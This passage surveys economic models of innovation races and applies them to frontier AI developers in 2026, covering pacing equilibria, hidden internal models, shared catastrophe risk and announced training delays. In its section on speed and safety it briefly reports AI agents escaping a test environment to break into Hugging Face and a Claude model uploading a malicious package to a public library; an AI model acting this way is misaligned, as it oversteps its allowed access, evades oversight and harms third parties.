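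The studies compare different things, so their findings need not conflict. Lerner compares firms in different positions, while Goettler and Gordon compare an industry with and without a rival. Followers may innovate more than leaders even in an industry where the leader would innovate faster without a rival.

Leaders innovated less in Lerner's study of disk drives, while winners did more follow-on work in Thompson and Kuhn's study of patent races. But a disk-drive maker could respond to a rival's denser drive by building an even denser one, whereas the loser of a patent race has to avoid the winner's claims. A patent therefore makes it harder for the follower to innovate next, in addition to rewarding the leader for what it has already invented.

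Followers in these industries could also learn a great deal from their rivals. Disk-drive makers had the same expectations about future drive sizes, drug companies benefited from each other's discoveries, and Intel and AMD exchanged licences. This may be why the field studies found so little sign that followers were discouraged. In Goettler and Gordon's simulation without such learning, the follower eventually gives up, and that simulation is a better guide to a race where the leader can keep its methods secret.

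## Adding a danger that every competitor shares

In the races described so far, a competitor can lose or waste its money, but somebody still collects the prize. Some research could destroy the prize for everyone. For example, a very capable AI system might escape its developer's control and harm others besides the company that built it. This danger gives the leader a reason to stop regardless of its rival's strength. If the danger comes only from the most advanced technology in existence, a follower adds no danger by catching up, so the leader can wait for the follower without making a disaster more likely.

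### Getting ahead of safety

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that each choose a speed of development between 0 (a pause) and 1 (top speed). A firm's capability is its total progress, so a year at top speed adds 1. The frontier is the higher of the two capabilities. The safety threshold is the level of capability the world can handle safely, and it rises at a fixed speed g, which is slower than top speed.

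There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. When the frontier is above it, disaster strikes at a hazard rate that may rise with the gap. A disaster ends both firms' profits forever. A pause does not remove the danger at once, because the frontier stays above the threshold until safety catches up.

Until a disaster occurs, firm i earns e^(αAᵢ − βAⱼ) a year, where Aᵢ is its own capability and Aⱼ its rival's. A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers that profit at rate β. Since α is larger than β, progress by both firms benefits both. Research costs nothing in this model, and each firm sees the other's progress immediately.

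Suppose α is 0.5, β is 0.3 and g is 0.5. If both firms race, each one's profit grows at 0.2 a year. If both pace, moving along the threshold at speed g, it grows at 0.1 a year without danger. Let the disaster rate be a constant λ everywhere above the threshold. At interest rate r, each firm's position is worth the following multiple of its current profit:

both pace: 1 / (r − 0.1)

both race: 1 / (r + λ − 0.2)

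Pacing is worth more than racing once λ exceeds 0.10 a year, the extra growth that racing brings. The general threshold is (1 − g)(α − β).

### When pacing and racing are equilibria

In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, a follower always races. The leader advances to the threshold or a chosen distance above it, then waits for the follower and safety to catch up. Once the firms are level at the threshold, they move along it together. The table uses an interest rate of 0.3.

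| Disaster rate | Value if both pace | Value if both race | Can joint pacing last? | Is always racing an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5 | 6.7 | No | Yes |
| 0.15 | 5 | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.30 | 5 | 2.5 | Yes | No |

At a rate of 0.15, each firm loses a fifth of its value when both race, but neither can avoid this loss by slowing down alone. If one slows down while its rival races, the rival still moves the frontier into danger, and the firm that slowed down is worth 2 instead of 4.

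A firm with a lead could keep the frontier safe, but only until its rival caught up. Meanwhile, it would give up profit growth of (1 − g)α, or 0.25 a year, to avoid a danger of 0.15 a year, so it prefers to race too. If its rival never slows down, a leader gains by slowing down only when the disaster rate exceeds 0.25. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's own examples, where the danger rises with distance, a leader that slows down against such a rival does only 1.5% worse than if it raced, but that is enough to keep it racing.

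Between the two boundaries, the outcome therefore depends on what each firm expects of the other, as it did when two firms were deciding whether to start a race. Allowing the firms to punish past behaviour doesn't change the lower boundary, because a threat to race forever can sustain permanent pacing only if pacing is worth more than racing.

Pacing also has to begin early. At a disaster rate of 0.15, level firms that are already above the threshold will wait for it to catch up only if that takes about a year or less. If it takes longer, they keep racing, because waiting would sacrifice growth while leaving them exposed to the danger.

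When the danger rises with distance, the same boundaries apply to an "effective" rate, which is the constant rate that would make racing from the threshold equally unattractive. Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain. In the example, raising g to 0.8 lowers the boundaries to 0.04 and 0.10.

### Progress that rivals can't see

AI developers often use a model internally before they release it. Fudenberg and Koh study a version of their model in which new capability stays hidden for a fixed time, during which it brings neither profit nor danger. A firm can then build a lead before its rival reacts.

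At a disaster rate of 0.15, a firm that breaks away from joint pacing is worth 4 if its rival responds at once and 10 if its rival never does. If the rival responds after L years, the firm is worth 10 − 6e^(−0.1L), which exceeds the 5 it would get from joint pacing once L is above about 1.8. Joint pacing can therefore last only if firms release their models within about 1.8 years. At a disaster rate of 0.20, joint pacing can last with a lag of up to 4.6 years, and at rates above 0.25 it can last with any lag.

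Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside a company could shorten the lag. Their calculation leaves out any danger from the hidden models themselves.

### When a firm can stop only once

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh instead assume that a firm can never restart once it stops. They also assume that the danger exists only while the frontier is advancing, so it ends as soon as both firms stop.

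If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, the technology never passes the level at which a firm would stop even if its rival had already stopped there. A firm that stops at that level knows that its rival will see this and stop too. The technology also reaches at least the level at which a monopolist would stop, because the last active firm has at least as much reason to continue as a monopolist would.

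Slow detection can remove the ceiling. In one example, the interest rate is 0.1, α is 0.5, β is 0.25 and the disaster rate is 1 a year, which means an average wait of only a year for the disaster. As multiples of current profit, a firm's position is worth:

- 10 if both firms stop now
- 1.18 if both race forever
- 0.74 if it stops and its rival never notices

Whether stopping first pays depends on how soon the rival notices. Racing forever is an equilibrium if the rival's chance of noticing, per year, is below

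rα / (λ − α + β) = 1/15

This happens when detection takes more than 15 years on average. If the disaster rate were 0.6 instead of 1, the limit would be 7 years, so a less dangerous race needs quicker detection. Even with quick detection, each firm would rather stop second, so the frontier may pass the ceiling while each waits for the other.

A firm may also suspect that its rival is irrational and will never stop. If noticing takes two years on average in the example, the result depends on how likely each firm thinks it is that the other is rational:

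- Below 9%, both firms race until the disaster in every equilibrium.
- Between 9% and 17%, stopping at once and racing forever are both equilibria.
- Above 17%, stopping at once is still an equilibrium, and two rational firms are increasingly unlikely to race forever. At 50%, the chance is at most 4.4%.

These thresholds are low because the disaster in the example is so likely that even a small hope of a response justifies stopping.

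Faster detection can undermine an agreement to stop before it starts to help. Suppose each firm thinks there is an 8% chance that the other is rational. They can agree to stop together if detecting whether the other has stopped takes more than 2.3 years on average. If it takes less, each firm prefers to keep racing until it has confirmed that the other stopped, so the agreement collapses. Stopping together becomes an equilibrium again only when detection takes less than seven months on average. In this example, the reversal occurs only when each firm puts the chance that the other is rational between about 7% and 12%, so it is a weak argument against better monitoring.

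The results also change if the danger remains after everyone has stopped. A firm then stops only when the proportional gain from more progress is no greater than λ′/(r + λ), where r is the interest rate, λ is the disaster rate, and λ′ is how fast progress raises the disaster rate. If r and λ′ are both 0.1, a firm stops at a gain of 0.5 or less when λ is 0.1, but only at 0.2 or less when λ is 0.4. A firm that already faces a severe permanent danger races for longer because it has less future profit to protect.

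### How much of the hurry comes from competition

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates how far competing AI developers would depart from the speed that would be best for them as a group. The model covers the period from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three developers each choose what share of their computing power to use to make AI more capable. Safety knowledge accumulates over time, so slower progress usually means less danger.

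Racing developers finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they all followed a shared rule that maximises their joint value, they would take 69 months and the chance would fall to 6%.

These numbers describe a scenario, not a forecast. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing developers spend half their computing power on capability research, and sets the strength of competition to produce that share. Only the figures for other situations, such as the 69 months, are outputs of the model. The common rule is extreme, since it cuts capability research to 0.06% of computing power. If the rule could delay the finish by at most a year, the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 47%.

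In the model, developers race for two reasons besides impatience. Finishing earlier improves a developer's chance of winning the commercial prize, and each developer takes into account only a third of the danger that its own speed creates. Gan removes these reasons one at a time to separate their effects.

| Reasons to race | Months to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Prize and uncounted danger | 18 | 75% |
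| Prize only | 37 | 33% |
| Uncounted danger only | 55 | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 69 | 6% |

Removing the prize first closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If developers are first made to count all of the danger, removing the prize closes only 39% of the gap. The average of the two is 65%. The order matters because the prize and the uncounted danger reinforce each other. A developer that counts only a third of the danger will accept three times as much of it for the same improvement in its chance of winning.

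The prize's average share falls to 44% if racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, so the prize is not always the main cause.

One developer's restraint reduces the danger much less than a common rule would. If one of the three cuts its research to 0.06% and the other two are free to respond, they reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, a drop only 27% as large as the rule would bring. The other two still create danger, and each still gains by finishing before the other. A voluntary promise by all three would not last, because each could gain by speeding up again.

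More safety work also reduces the danger by less than it would if developers didn't speed up in response. When every developer has to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, they raise their capability research from 50% to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe is still 54%. If every developer in the model published its findings immediately, nobody could get ahead and each would bear the full danger of its own research, so they would slow to the pace of the common rule.

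### When the follower is dangerous too

A leader's pause is less useful if a follower can cause a disaster from behind the frontier. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries, where the follower has its own disaster rate and learns about safety half as fast as the leader.

The leader can pause for longer than its lead suggests, because part of the follower's progress comes from copying, which slows as the gap closes. If u is the ratio of copying to the follower's own research, a leader that halts stays ahead for

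lead × (1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u

If copying provides four-fifths of the follower's progress, u is 4, and a six-month lead lasts about twelve months. A leader that slows down without halting keeps its lead as long as it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research.

In Gan's scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race, 29% if the leader alone pauses for a year and 27% if both do. The leader's pause therefore achieves nearly as much as a joint one, but only if the first country to finish also ends the danger from the other. Without that assumption, the chance of catastrophe after a two-year joint pause rises from 7% to 79%.

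*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also finds that a leader may pause while the follower races. In its model, two countries each choose once whether to pause or race, and racing carries a 15% risk of disaster. Both race if they care less about a disaster than about losing, especially when they are nearly level. Both pause if they fear a disaster enough. When their fear is between these levels, a leader that is far ahead may pause while the follower races to overtake it.

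### Why a bigger disaster may not deter anyone

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, concludes, contrary to Fudenberg and Koh, that the size of a shared disaster has no effect on the race. Suppose releasing an AI system costs 10 and the system has an 80% chance of being safe. If it is safe, the firm that releases it gets a prize of V and its rival gets nothing. If it is unsafe, both lose D. Because a firm's expected loss from disaster is the same whichever firm releases first, releasing first is better than coming second whenever 0.8V exceeds 10, or V exceeds 12.5.

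By contrast, the release has a positive expected value for the firm only if V exceeds (10 + 0.2D)/0.8, which is 37.5 if D is 100 and 262.5 if D is 1,000. A larger disaster therefore widens the range of prizes for which firms release a system they expect to make them worse off.

The disagreement comes from different assumptions about what happens if a firm holds back. Tan assumes that the rival releases its own system with the same chance of disaster, so holding back does not reduce the risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, holding back can prevent the disaster because the rival may see it and respond. Choosing between them requires judging whether the rival would go ahead anyway.

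### Which older results survive

| Model | Older result that survives | Older result that fails or is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Fudenberg and Koh, pacing | A leader may ease off | A lead never makes the follower give up |
| Fudenberg and Koh, permanent stops | Firms reason backwards from the point where a lone firm would stop | Threats to restart, which would need reversible stops |
| Gan, three developers | Rivalry makes each firm work harder | Nobody reacts to being ahead or behind |
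| Gan, two countries | A follower that can copy stays close | The follower's effort does not fall with distance |
| Roussel and colleagues | Nearly level rivals are the most likely to race | Nobody can respond to a rival's choice |
| Tan | Fear of coming second brings the release forward | The value of waiting for a safer system |

The effect of adding rivals again depends on the model's assumptions. With two developers in Gan's model, each devotes 11% of its computing power to capability research. With three, each devotes 50%, and with four, 95%, the most the model allows. These figures assume that the total danger at a given speed stays the same however many developers there are. If each newcomer instead adds the same amount of danger, each developer's effort can fall as more join, although the total danger still rises in Gan's examples.

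A shared danger also changes how a relaxed leader reacts to an approaching rival. In the earlier races, which had no such danger, the leader usually sped up. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, a leader at the threshold keeps to the safe speed and lets the follower catch up, because joint pacing begins once they are level.

The follower in that model never gives up because its research is free. If staying in the race were expensive, as in the two-step race with a fixed cost, a follower might quit when it fell behind. The leader could then slow down, but if it paused for long enough, the follower might find it worthwhile to return.

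## Applying the results to frontier AI developers with a lead

Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reported on November 30 that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, would start training its next model at least six weeks late to improve security and safety. Anthropic was probably ahead of its rivals at the time, so the delay is an example of a leader using its lead for something other than progress. How much a leader loses by slowing down depends on the same factors as in any other race, and most of these are now at least partly understood for AI.

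### Whether followers can overtake

Karpf wrote in a critical essay in September 2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, that Anthropic was winning the AI race and "beating OpenAI at its own game". OpenAI had led after releasing ChatGPT in 2022, so the lead has changed hands at least once. Karpf's evidence is mainly commercial, and the company with the best business may not have the best model. Still, developers that have seen the leader change have good reason to keep competing, so the discouragement effect is probably weak among the top few.

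The best measurements compare closed models, which customers can use only through the developer, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into one index of capability. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones on this index by an average of four months, or 8 points. That is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Another analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. The private tests are probably the better guide, because developers can't train on their questions.

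Open-weight developers have repeatedly matched the leaders' earlier models. The research firm SemiAnalysis finds that they matched OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo only in July 2024, when the stronger GPT-4o was already available. An open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek matched GPT-4o that December. These followers have kept competing for years without taking the lead, which is strong evidence against applying the models in which a tiny head start ends the race.

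The leaders are further ahead than their released models suggest. Mills (2026) writes in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both Anthropic and OpenAI have internal models far more powerful than anything they sell. Mills's sources don't say how many months ahead the internal models are. Followers can't see this part of the lead, which is another reason to expect them to stay in the race.

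### Whether a lead builds on itself

Developers now use their own models to build the next ones. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how its staff went from using chatbots for short pieces of code to agents that write entire files. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because models are helping to build their successors. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), from the newsletter Interconnects, adds that closed developers may be able to train directly on feedback from their users.

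If these advantages keep growing, the race will resemble Doraszelski's case of increasing returns, in which a follower with little knowledge gains little from its efforts. There is no clear sign of this in the measurements so far. An earlier estimate by Epoch AI put the gap at three months, or about 7 points, only slightly less than the current 8 points. But a recent speed-up would appear first in unreleased models, so a widening lead is a plausible prediction that the public data can't yet test.

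Followers can also learn from the leader by training on a stronger model's outputs (distillation). Epoch AI's gap already reflects whatever followers gain this way, but doesn't separate it from the gains from their own research. Under Gan's formula for a follower that copies, a leader that stops with a four-month lead stays ahead for four months if the follower copies nothing, 5.5 months if copying provides half of the follower's progress, and eight months if it provides four-fifths. A leader whose rivals depend on distillation therefore has more time before they catch up than the measured gap suggests, especially if it stops releasing models for them to copy.

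### What second place pays, and whether the race has an end

Several developers earn money from AI at the same time. Interconnects counts four substantial providers of closed models, and notes that many customers still pay for the most intelligent model even though open ones have improved. But the price of a task falls sharply once an open model can do it. A runner-up therefore has to build a competitive model to earn its second prize, and has limited time to profit from that model.

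The size of the second prize is much less certain. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, but Karpf credited it with only two consecutive profitable quarters. Most of the rewards developers are competing for are still in the future, so today's profits are a poor guide to what first and second place will be worth.

Developers' behaviour will also depend on whether they believe the race has an end. Interconnects describes closed models as continually opening up more valuable tasks, which leaves open models always catching up. A race like that has no final winner. But in Dwarkesh Podcast's *We are near the end of the exponential*, Amodei expects "a country of geniuses in a data center" within a few years. If the first developer to reach that point could use it to stay ahead permanently, the race would have an end, and evenly matched rivals would compete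 hardest as they approached it.

### Speed, safety and doubt

Developers can probably gain time by doing less safety work, but it is hard to show that rivalry has made them do so. In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a real public software library. These incidents show that developers' precautions were inadequate, but they might have been inadequate without competition too. Several employees told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety.

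Developers can't fix some of the resulting defects with an update. If someone steals a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), the developer can't get them back. A delay to improve security is therefore more valuable than a delay to polish a product.

There is much less doubt about whether AI can become more capable. An unreleased version of Claude has already helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem that had been open for more than 150 years. Developers are therefore unlikely to become discouraged because success is slow. Their doubts are about whether they can control AI. Mills reports that researchers have no technical solution for controlling the most advanced models, and that insiders disagree about whether one is possible.

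Rivals can learn from each other's accidents, as drug companies learn from each other's failed trials. Amodei argues that every frontier developer should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it, and says that similar but less severe incidents have happened at Anthropic. A serious accident at one developer would probably slow others, but there are too few cases to say by how much.

### Feared rivals and possible deals

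Fear of China clearly influences how Americans talk about the race. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) begins its argument against stopping altogether with the need to prevent authoritarian states from building AI first. A Treasury official quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) says that the United States can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause". Murgia's *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?* (2026) attributes part of the race to a rivalry within the United States, the deep split between OpenAI and Anthropic.

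These statements support the prediction that fear keeps developers working, but they don't show how much effort it adds, because the companies also want the prize. A leader that fears one rival in particular can try to slow that rival down instead of speeding up. Amodei's proposal to keep restricting exports to China while American companies slow down together is consistent with this.

A binding agreement on speed looks unlikely without governments. Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, but Gan points out that it covers safety controls and audits, has no penalties and sets no limit on speed. In Gan's model, developers still have as much to gain from speeding up as they did before the accord. Amodei notes that some kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult. The Council on Foreign Relations quotes Anthropic's view that a meaningful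 pause would need several well-funded developers in several countries to agree.

Verification has made more progress. Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who have much the same access as employees, which could help rivals confirm that a developer has slowed its internal work.

### The price of a spent lead

The two-step race gives a rough estimate of how much a leader loses by letting a follower catch up. If the winner takes all and a leader with one step left lets a follower with two steps left draw level, the value of the leader's position falls from 0.53 to 0.30 of the prize, a loss of 0.23. The table repeats this calculation for other prizes and adds the loss from a fixed pause.

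| What the loser gets | Follower draws level | Leader alone pauses six weeks | Leader alone pauses a year | Both pause a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 automatically | 0.08 | 0.009 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| 0.4 if it also finishes | 0.14 | 0.011 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Nothing | 0.23 | 0.012 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| A loss of 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.020 | 0.14 | 0.04 |

In the columns where the leader pauses alone, the follower continues at its usual effort, and the leader resumes early if the follower catches up. Even a pause by both firms hurts the leader, because it has to wait longer for the prize.

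The second row is probably closest to a leading AI developer's current position, although the 0.4 is an assumption. The third row fits a developer that expects the first very powerful system to decide the race, and the last row fits one that dreads a particular rival.

A leader loses far less by pausing briefly than by giving up its whole lead. In the winner-take-all case, it loses about a twentieth as much from a six-week pause as from letting the follower draw level, because the follower has only a 3% chance of completing its step in that time. The last row also shows why fearful leaders ask their rivals to pause too. Such a leader loses 0.14 by pausing alone for a year, but only 0.04 if its rival also pauses. With an automatic second prize, it makes hardly any difference whether the rival pauses.

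These figures leave out any reduction in risk from pausing. Suppose the leader thinks it has a 75% chance of avoiding a disaster that would destroy the whole prize, and that this danger doesn't change how hard either firm works. In the winner-take-all case, a six-week pause is worthwhile for the leader if it raises that chance to 77%, and a year's pause if it raises it to 91%. Letting the follower catch up would not be worthwhile even if it removed the danger completely, because a certain 0.30 is worth less than a 75% chance of 0.53. With an automatic second prize, letting the follower catch up would be worthwhile if it raised the chance to 87%.

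Several other omissions could raise or lower the price:

- Steps in AI may be shorter. The leader in the example needs about two years on average for its last step. If a developer needs only months, six weeks is a much larger part of the race.
- There are more than two competitors, and each extra one makes a level position worth less.
- Computing power keeps growing during a pause, so the leader can move faster afterwards. In Gan's scenario, halving the share of computing power used for capability research delays the finish only from 18 months to 22.
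- The leader may have influence that it would lose by falling back. Amodei argues that other companies copy a leader's safety practices more readily, but concedes that being ahead also speeds up the field.

### What leaders have said and done

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. As *Racing to Ruin* recounts, Hassabis answered "I think so", and Amodei agreed that a pause like that would be better for the world but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

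In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading developers, including senior executives, asked the American government to help build the tools for a slowdown (Fortune, 2026). Amodei called for a slower pace in September, and Fudenberg and Koh note that Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk soon expressed support. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had by then been in contact for several weeks.

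A leader gives up little by proposing a joint slowdown, and it has a reason to do so even if it expects no agreement, because an agreement would preserve its lead. Amodei similarly says that a coordinated slowdown would provide time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage.

Actual delays are better evidence, and there are two. Altman said that the Hugging Face incident had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, Rojas (2026) reports that Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining, the first main stage of training, from November to January and moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to projects such as alignment. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new model to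 improve later ones.

Anthropic delayed its model before its rivals had promised to do the same, so its leaders don't make every delay conditional on reciprocity. They may have expected this one to do little commercial harm. The delay does not affect models already on sale, and *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares jumped on the news. Share prices move for many reasons, but investors evidently did not treat the delay as a serious loss. The leaders' willingness to delay will face a harder test in January. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company could wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress.

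Neither delay followed a rival's release. OpenAI reacted to its own accident, and Anthropic said it was not reacting to any particular incident. Both delays fit the models in which competitors share a danger better than those in which a leader relaxes because its rival is far behind. The evidence that rivalry speeds developers up is more general. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) suggests that the AI boom might have arrived more slowly if the two companies had not competed, but nobody can observe what would have happened in that case.

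Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that the company sometimes does the right thing at a cost but says at other times it doesn't. Mowshowitz also objects that a company racing to lead makes others race, which would reduce the benefit of any later pause.

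### OpenAI's promise to stop and assist

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI makes an unusual promise to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI does. The charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project succeeds within two years.

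The promise's current status is unclear. The document that contains it was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026. But *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published that April, does not repeat the promise and says only that OpenAI expects periods when it will need to collaborate with other efforts. Euronews (2026) concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside.

In the two-step race, a follower that stops gives up a position worth 0.05 if it is one step behind, and 0.30 if it is level with its rival and each has one step left. OpenAI would therefore give up the least by keeping its promise when the other project is clearly ahead. The promise is also easy to avoid, because OpenAI can judge for itself whether a rival is aligned with its values and close enough to success. No public record shows OpenAI applying it to Anthropic, despite Anthropic's apparent lead.

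### How far AI resembles disk drives

Followers in the disk-drive industry innovated more than leaders, and firms that were behind stayed in business for years. There are good reasons to expect the same in AI. Test scores rank models fairly clearly, as storage density ranked disk drives. Each new model is soon surpassed, and followers can learn from what leaders release. Because of the replacement effect, followers also gain more than the leader from a better model. If the comparison holds, leads will stay small and no developer will have much to spend on safety.

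As with disk drives, frequent changes at the top of a ranking would not prove that developers are reacting to each other, because launch schedules alone could produce them.

The comparison with disk drives is weaker in other ways. An AI developer's lead might build on itself because its models could help to design their successors, which disk drives could not do. The replacement effect is also likely to be smaller in AI, because an old model loses much of its value within months whatever its owner does. An AI developer can benefit from a better model without releasing it, by using it in its own research, whereas a disk-drive maker had to sell a better drive to benefit from it. Finally, an AI model could cause a disaster for the whole industry, a risk that disk-drive makers did not face.

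The disk drive industry is therefore a better guide to competition between released models than between internal ones. Competition between internal models will matter more if AI takes over most of the research. If the leader's advantage on private tests grew steadily, that would be an early sign that the comparison no longer holds.

### Which results carry over

| Result | For frontier AI developers | Reason |
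|---|---|---|
| Rivalry raises effort | Carries over | Several developers are close enough to compete for first place |
| Followers that can copy stay close | Carries over | Open-weight models have stayed within months of the frontier |
| Secrecy makes agreements harder to keep | Carries over | The strongest models are internal |
| A second prize makes a lead cheaper to spend | Carries over with changes | A runner-up must earn the prize, and its size is unknown |
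| Past work lets a leader ease off | Carries over with changes | Models may keep improving research, but the leader can't be sure that followers will stay behind |
| Fear of a rival raises effort | Carries over with changes | Developers fear foreign states more openly than each other, and can try to hold the feared rival back |
| Competition lowers quality | Carries over with changes | Poor safety can harm everyone, and accidents have also caused delays |
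| Bad news about one project slows others | Carries over with changes | The doubt is about control, and only a few incidents are public |
| An incumbent delays to protect old profits | Mostly fails | Rivals soon displace old models anyway |
| A small lead makes the follower quit | Fails so far | Followers have continued for years while behind |
| Buying the follower ends the race | Fails | There are too many rivals, some of them in other countries |
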